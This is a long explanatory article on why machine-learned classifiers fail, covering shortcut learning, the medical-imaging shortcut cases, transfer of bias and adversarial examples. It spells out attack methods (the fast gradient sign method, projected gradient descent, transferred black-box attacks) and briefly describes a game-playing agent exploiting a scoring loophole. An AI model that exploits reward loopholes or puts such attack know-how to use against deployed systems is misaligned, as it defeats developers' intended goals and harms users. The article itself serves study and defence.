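# Strange and brittle failures of AI systems, and how transfer learning carries biases from one task to another

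## How learned systems are trained, tested and reused

In machine learning, developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They build image classifiers, translation programs and chatbots this way. These systems can score well on tests and then fail in ways their developers did not foresee, sometimes on inputs that a person would find easy. Developers also rarely start from scratch. They usually adapt a model that was trained for another purpose, and the new model can inherit the faults of the earlier training as well as its strengths. Both problems arise from the ordinary ways developers train, test and reuse models.

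### Fitting and scoring a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In a classifier for photographs, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a score for each possible label. The classifier is usually a deep neural network, which passes the pixels through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels (the training error), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this step, known as gradient descent, many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure specifies how the network should arrive at a label, so the network can come to rely on any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error.

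A low training error proves little by itself, because a large network can memorise its examples. Developers therefore set part of the data aside before training and score the finished model on it. A model that has only memorised its training examples does badly on this held-out data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard practice of splitting the data at random, which ensures that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning that one process produced and selected them all. The held-out score then estimates how often the model will be right on further data from that process.

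The estimate covers only that one process. Once in use, a system may be given photographs from another country, a different camera or a different season. This difference between the data used for training and testing and the data encountered in use is called distribution shift. Random splitting does not show how a model will cope with it, and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that it makes matters worse. Their example is MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling discards information about how the data change from one source to the next, which a developer would need to guess which patterns will hold in new data.

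### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the danger with a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90% of the cow photographs in a collection show grass and 90% of the camel photographs show sand, while the remaining tenth of each shows the other kind of ground. The developer holds out 1,000 photographs of each animal for testing. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would get 900 of each right, an accuracy of 90%.

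A second test set could reverse the proportions, with 90% of the cows on sand and 90% of the camels on grass. The same rule would then get only 100 of the 1,000 cows and 100 of the 1,000 camels right, an accuracy of 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. In general, the rule's accuracy equals the share of photographs that show the animal on its usual ground, so the 90% score on the held-out test measured how often people photograph cows on grass and camels on sand.

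A competing rule that goes by the animal's shape might score 85% on both test sets, because some animals are far away or half hidden. A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score will choose the rule that goes by the ground, and gradient descent tends to favor that rule too, because it works to reduce training error.

The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. That judgement depends on where the system will be used, so it cannot be made from a single pool of photographs alone. For a farm that only photographs its own pastures, grass may be a useful clue. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual test because it relies on a spurious correlation. Bias here means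 a model's systematic dependence on a feature that should not affect its answer, such as the ground in a photograph of a cow. Social bias is one variety, in which the feature is a person's sex or skin colour.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, to show how little the standard test reveals. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, so the test score can't be used to tell which one the network has learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which showed that the network had relied on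 position.

One remedy is to keep data from different sources separate. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies in strength, but the shape of a cow stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues used this idea to develop a training method that penalises features whose best use differs between sources. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of the method in text classification, notes that it depends on the spurious link varying across the training sets.

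The same effect has been measured, though none of this work trained an actual cow-versus-camel classifier. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, labelled a few photographs of cows. Clarifai gave a cow in an alpine pasture the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

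Their main experiment is more systematic. It used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Camera traps are motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife. Each one stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize 15 classes of animal, using pictures from ten of the locations. It misclassified 19.06% of the pictures that the same cameras took on other days and 41.04% of the pictures from nine new locations, though the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar.

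The background seems to have caused some of the errors. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rate to 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones. This more than halved the error rate in both cases, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ from place to place, and a tight crop removes none of these differences. Real shifts are usually less clear-cut than the cow-and-camel story, because several things change at once and it takes further experiments to find the one that mattered. The problem remains, and *WildIng* (2026), which proposes a model for recognising wildlife across regions, still uses this dataset as one of its two tests.

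### Reusing a trained model

Beery and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on images of animals. Training a model on one task or dataset and then adapting it to another is called transfer learning. The first model is the source model, the task the developer adapts it to is the target task, and the further training on a smaller dataset is fine-tuning.

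The most common reason to adapt an existing model is scarce data. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a researcher whose carefully cleaned set of animal pictures is too small to train an accurate classifier from scratch. The researcher instead downloads and adapts a source model that someone else trained on a huge collection. The other reason is cost, since most of the expensive training is already done.

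Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared fine-tuning an ImageNet model with training from scratch, using 16 network designs and 12 image datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training pictures. Fine-tuning was more accurate in 189 of the 192 combinations. It was also faster. With one of the networks, it came close to its best accuracy after an average of 26 passes through the data, against 444 for training from scratch. The accuracy advantage shrinks as the target dataset grows, and for some narrow tasks it shrinks fast. In telling one aircraft model from another, training from scratch caught up at 1,600 pictures.

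Developers adapt a source model in two main ways, and the choice has a large effect on what carries over from the source task. All the layers but the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, which may respond to fur, stripes, grass or things with no name. The last layer only weighs these features to produce scores for the labels. In fixed-feature transfer, the developer retrains just the last layer and freezes the rest, so the features stay as the source task left them. If they respond strongly to grass and hardly at all to the outline of a hoof, the new last layer can use only that information.

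Full-network fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights and lets gradient descent change all the layers. This takes more computation but usually gives a better classifier. Kornblith and colleagues found that it outperformed fixed features in 179 of their 192 combinations. With very few examples, between 47 and 800 in total, fixed features did about as well or better. Full-network fine-tuning can in principle rewrite a bad feature, but it does so only where the target examples produce an error that training can reduce.

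### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot is the product of several rounds of this kind of reuse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for large language models, describes the typical sequence. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Training raises the sum $\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue any text, which is different from answering a question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it with almost the same formula on pairs of prompts and good sample answers, so that it imitates the answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores each one, and training shifts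 the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward signal, may come from a program that checks a mathematical result or from a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential version. Contractors wrote sample answers, which went into a supervised dataset of about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked several answers by preference, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Reinforcement learning against this reward model then used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Recent recipes are longer. The one in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages: supervised fine-tuning, six rounds of reinforcement learning for particular skills and tool use, and a final round on human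 preferences.

Later training stages reuse data from earlier ones, as well as weights. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers that came mostly from the supervised model, with some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Later systems reuse data much more heavily. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model for step-by-step reasoning that was trained by alternating the two methods: a little supervised training, then reinforcement learning, then supervised training again on answers from the reinforced model, then more reinforcement learning. The second supervised round used rejection sampling, which means drawing many answers and keeping the ones that pass a check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the resulting dataset at roughly 800,000 samples.

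The developers of *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) drew four candidate solutions per question from a model trained with reinforcement learning and kept those whose final answer passed the same check that had served as the reward. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these solutions. The fresh copy inherited no weights from the reinforced model, so anything it picked up from that model came through the text. Checking only the final answers would not remove other features the solutions share, such as odd phrasing.

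OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of a verbal habit in its models, reports that behaviour rewarded in one setting can spread to others, and that it can spread further when developers reuse the model's outputs as supervised data in later training.

### Three kinds of failure

When a classifier fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach that nobody took to fool it, the failure is an accidental one under distribution shift. Researchers can look for such failures by testing on data from new places, as Beery and colleagues did. An error rate of 41% is then a useful estimate of how often the classifier will fail, at least in places like those in the sample.

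A classifier's average performance on typical inputs gives almost no information about its performance on the worst ones, which an adversary can search for. An error rate of one picture in a thousand may be good enough for ordinary use, but a person who can try ten thousand pictures will probably find one that the classifier gets wrong. Some attackers instead construct an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Geirhos and colleagues regard such attacks as tests on the worst possible shifted data for a given model, and in that sense they are the same kind of test as the cow on the beach.

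Behaviour carried over from earlier training can appear without an attacker or an unusual picture. Suppose a developer adapts the cow-and-camel network to tell sheep from goats, and makes sure both animals appear equally often on grass. If the new classifier still relies on the ground, inspecting the sheep and goat pictures won't reveal the cause, which lies in a dataset the developer may never have seen. Salman and colleagues call this bias transfer. Comparing the classifier with one trained from scratch on the same pictures would help expose the problem, but the lack of data that led the developer to use a source model can make that comparison hard to run. A single incident can also fall into more than one category, as when an attacker learns which source model a company used and exploits a weakness inherited from it.

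## Right answers for the wrong reasons, up to 2021

In the early twentieth century, a German horse named Hans became famous for answering spoken questions by tapping a hoof. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcut research, reports that a careful examination found Hans relied on subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions and could not answer when he could not see a face. His correct answers were therefore no evidence that he understood language. Researchers now call a model that depends on an unintended cue a Clever Hans predictor. The test that exposed Hans removed the cue and left the rest of the task unchanged, and most of the studies that later exposed shortcuts in image classifiers used some version of it.

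### The tank detector that learned the weather

Machine learning has its own Clever Hans story, though the evidence for it is much weaker. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on held-out photographs but failed on new ones, because the photographer had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the ones without tanks on sunny days.

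*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, collects decades of retellings and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on whether the tanks appear in sunshine or under cloud, whether they are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the mistake is discovered within hours or during a demonstration for officers. The earliest printed version in the collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

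Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and neither he nor the 1964 paper on the system mentions a failure. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier, and had said afterwards that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody appears to have checked whether he was right. The essay suggests that retelling turned Fredkin's remark into a finding, which is plausible, though no record shows that he was commenting on Kanal's system.

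A newer story has begun to change in the same way. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice the flaw. The essay quotes a 2017 retelling in which the network learned to do this by accident.

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but thinks the tank story exaggerates it. Developers now routinely even out the brightness of their pictures, start from networks trained on varied photographs, and inspect which parts of a picture influence the answer. He argues that if the problem were common, people would cite real cases instead of the tank story. Several well-documented cases exist, although they concern research models more than systems in use.

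### A copyright tag on the horses

One of these cases also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in different parts of a picture and applies a simple linear rule to the summary. The other was a deep network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL pictures. On horses they scored almost the same, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.)

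To find out what produced these scores, the researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the classifier's output and works backwards, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. Every pixel $p$ ends up with a relevance $R_p$, and the relevances add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score that the classifier gives picture $x$ for "horse". In the heat maps, the deep network's relevance fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell mostly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the makers of the benchmark had not noticed.

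A heat map depends on the method used to compute it, so the researchers also altered the pictures. The Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse when they erased the tag from a horse picture, but it did find one when they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a meadow. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network. The tag can't explain the Fisher vector classifier's whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. But many of those pictures came from riding competitions, and the classifier also relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats by the water and labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

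The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the heat maps by eye, and found it only with a program that sorted the maps into clusters. They then confirmed that a different kind of padding strongly changed the network's output. Heat maps are therefore a weaker safeguard than Branwen's essay implies, because a person has to look at enough of them and recognise the pattern.

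### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai had many patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as possible.

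The researchers trained a network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two training sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The same network reached an AUC of only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher than both because it also compared patients from different hospitals. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs compared, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a model that recognises the hospital can rank those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate,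 ignoring the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

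To test whether the pneumonia network exploited this, the researchers built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each site and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sites had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The stronger link between hospital and disease raised the score on held-out images, the usual test, without improving diagnosis in Indiana. Diagnosis there may have become worse, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to be sure.

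### COVID-19 and the limits of outside tests

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups built detectors from even more lopsided data, with all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. A model could therefore use any systematic difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this approach with 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 images from the NIH as negatives. The resulting models did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the region of Valencia, Spain.

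The researchers then checked other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop. The papers might also have printed unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients with normal-looking lungs. But counting only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease did not close the gap.

Editing the images gave stronger evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. It lowered the log odds for the positive patient by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The models also responded to the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images.

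The researchers tried to fix this by taking both positive and negative images from the Valencia region, but the models still did badly on outside data. The two collections came from different periods, and one covered a single hospital while the other covered several.

A good score at an outside hospital does not rule out shortcuts either, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues' networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either could be linked to the diagnosis there too. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, though they inferred this from several experiments because they could not measure the share directly. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that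 detects the tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### Texture and shape

Even when a classifier relies on the object itself, rather than on tags, tokens or padding, it can use that object differently from a person. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

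The experimenters then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. This network relied on shape 81% of the time, which showed that the architecture could learn to use shape. The earlier network had relied on texture because texture was enough to classify ordinary photographs. In their 2020 review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues add that texture is a real attribute of an object, and that it becomes a problem when a model ignores the object's other attributes.

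The 2019 result no longer holds for vision models in general. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model with 22 billion parameters chose shape over texture in 87% of such conflicts. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the test because it forces a choice between two cues. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that the networks depended mostly on local shape (small pieces of outline). Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, still list texture bias among the weaknesses of networks trained on labelled pictures. For such networks, the size of the bias, and perhaps its existence, depends on how it is measured.

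### Why training does not favour the intended rule

The 2020 review fits these cases into one framework, which sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Each group in the table below is a subset of the one above it, and the examples apply the framework to the horse pictures.

| Group of rules | A rule that gets no further | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Answer "horse" every time | On the training pictures |
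| Rules that fit the training pictures | Memorise each picture | On held-out pictures |
| Rules that also pass the ordinary test | Go by tags and hurdles | On pictures from elsewhere |
| Rules that also pass tests under distribution shift | Go by the animal, as intended | |

The ordinary test can't separate a shortcut from the intended rule, and neither can training. In its basic form, training looks for a rule $f$ with a low average error on the $n$ training examples:

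$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the answer is. Two rules that give the same answers on all the training pictures have the same average error, however much they differ on other pictures. A larger collection helps only if it includes pictures on which the two rules disagree. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

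Which rule a network learns depends partly on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its design and training. In the stars-and-moons experiment, the network learned to go by position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network's design would have ruled out that shortcut, because it applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the picture. The usual training objective also rewards any feature that separates the categories, so a classifier that can tell horses from cars by a tag gains little from also learning what a horse's legs look like.

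Chance also affects how a model behaves outside its ordinary test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two copies could differ by five points.

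A developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would have learned almost nothing about how it handles pixelated pictures. But the spread was only 0.2 points on another stress test, ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. The copies all did much worse there than on ImageNet, by nearly the same amount, so the random seed explains little of that failure.

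### Is the dataset to blame?

One reply is that a shortcut is the dataset's fault, not the learner's. The network found a pattern that was in its training data, so the remedy is to collect better data. Several experiments support this. Zech and colleagues removed the gap between the inside and outside scores by giving the two hospitals equal pneumonia rates, and ResNet-50 relied on shape after training on repainted photographs.

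*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines COVID-19 X-ray collections using "detectives", models that each respond to a single irrelevant cue, such as the sharpness of the image. If a detective can separate positive from negative patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that no detective was built to find.

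Other results are hard to explain by the dataset alone. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had identical training data and still differed on pixelated pictures. The Fisher vector classifier used the copyright tag and the deep network did not, although this comparison is weaker because the network had also been trained on ImageNet and a later edition of PASCAL. That earlier training may have kept it from relying on the tag, but such training does not always prevent shortcuts, since the main networks in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies had also been trained on ImageNet first. The researchers had added the aeroplane padding to the original photographs themselves.

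Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that had learned to play a pinball video game by trial and error, rather than from a fixed collection of labelled examples. Without using the flippers, it moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn after a few strong nudges, but the video game allowed them.

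Changing the learner does not easily fix this problem, however. Gowda and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds on artificial backgrounds, using pictures in which waterbirds appeared over water and landbirds over land. The network recognised 76.95% of waterbirds over water but only 12.53% over land. Inserting a fixed block from a language model raised these figures to 86.84% and 20.16%, so the gap between the backgrounds did not shrink.

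The data seem to determine which shortcuts are available, while the learner's design, its earlier training and chance seem to affect which ones it uses. Better data is still the more dependable remedy when developers know what to correct, as the experiment with equal pneumonia rates shows, but often they don't know. The copyright tags in PASCAL went unnoticed for almost a decade. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished with 100% accuracy between X-rays taken in the emergency department and those taken on the wards. The researchers had to go through the images by hand to find that the emergency department used another manufacturer's scanners and stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

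## Adversarial examples and the first rounds of attack and repair, 2013 to 2020

The classifiers that relied on copyright tags and hospital markers failed on pictures that nobody had made to fool them. In 2013, researchers began to look for failures on purpose. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it wrong. They found one for every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and people could hardly see the difference. The weakness came from ordinary training, not from data that an attacker had tampered with to plant a backdoor trigger (a pattern that later switches a model to a chosen answer).

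### Searching for the smallest change

Training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the pictures alone. The search for an adversarial example does the reverse. For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change $r$ that minimises

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\, l)$$

while keeping every pixel within the valid range of brightness. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The constant $c$ sets the balance, and the search tries different values to find a change that is as small as possible and still produces the label $l$.

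The researchers altered a series of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, an ImageNet network, classified them all as "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. On MNIST's handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but a network got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Testing on images with some noise added would therefore not have revealed the problem to developers.

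The same change could also fool other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes just large enough to fool the first network on every test digit caused the second to misclassify 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes from 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The two networks shared no training examples, so the weakness could not be due to one particular training sample.

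This transfer between models matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a company's model can develop the attack on a different one. Transferred attacks are less reliable than direct ones, as the gap between 43% and 100% shows. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists later work that also found adversarial examples in object detection, speech recognition and language processing.

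### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely among normal pictures, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation. It starts with a classifier that has no hidden layers. The classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive or "dog" if it is negative.

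Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All the effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

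Suppose $m$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.01, which makes $\epsilon$ about two and a half steps of brightness. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so its score can move by 0.01 × 0.01 × 784, or about 0.08. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its score can move by about 15. If the photograph originally scored 3, for "cat", it could now score −12, and the model would confidently classify it as "dog". Raising or lowering each value at random by the same amount would typically move the photograph's score by only about 0.04, because most of the effects cancel out. The comparison between the two sizes assumes that the average weight stays the same as pictures grow, which training does not guarantee.

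Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a simple classifier that told threes from sevens. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see the change but can still read the digits easily.

Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a cheap attack on a linear model should therefore work on a deep one too. Their fast gradient sign method calculates once how the network's error changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

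$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the error. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.25, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. If two models learn similar weights for the same task, the same change shifts both models' scores in the same direction.

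*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by finding exactly where a network's output bends as a picture changes along a straight line. Pictures and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and the output bent more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's main assumption. That seems right for the literal claim that the network is linear around each picture. But an output can bend many times and still rise fairly steadily, which would explain why the one-step attack works anyway.

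### Training on the worst case

The obvious repair is to train on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this and reduced the error rate on their altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that when the permitted changes were large, networks trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to an attack that took several steps.

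Mądry and colleagues instead wrote down what a resistant network should achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The set $S$ contains every change the attacker may make, such as all those that move no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximum is the largest error these changes can cause on a picture $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pictures and labels, and the outer minimum means choosing the weights that make this average as low as possible. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the maximum.

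Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point within the permitted range. It then repeatedly takes a small step that increases the error and resets any pixel beyond the limit to the limit. The training program then updates the weights on the altered picture. With seven attack steps for each update, training takes several times as much computation as usual.

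If the attack regularly missed much worse changes, the network would be learning to resist the wrong ones. To check whether it did, the researchers ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The runs produced different altered pictures but very similar levels of error. This is good evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though it can't rule out a rare exception.

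They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Under their strongest attack, which changed each pixel by up to 8 steps, the network got 45.8% of the test pictures right. On unaltered pictures it scored 87.3%, while the same design scored 95.2% after ordinary training. The method therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight points, and the network still got more than half the pictures wrong under attack. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 with the networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Giving more weight to robustness in training raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on unaltered pictures.

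Robust training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small ones against the strong attack, the networks gave the same answer to every picture, although ordinary training had made them accurate.

The protection depends on $S$, the set of changes the network is trained to withstand. A network trained on MNIST to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel lost accuracy sharply when the changes were slightly larger. Real photographs also vary by more than any small per-pixel limit allows. A photograph of a cow on a beach differs from one of a cow on grass in almost every pixel, so resistance to tiny changes doesn't ensure that a classifier will recognise the cow on the beach.

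### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training required a lot of computation, and other researchers proposed defences that needed less and seemed to work better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences that the International Conference on Learning Representations had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's design and weights and the defence itself. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven was a method for characterising adversarial examples that its developers had not intended as a defence.

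The standard attacks use the gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. A defence can make the gradient useless for this without making the network any harder to fool. The researchers who first evaluated such defences ran the standard attacks and took their failure as a sign of robustness.

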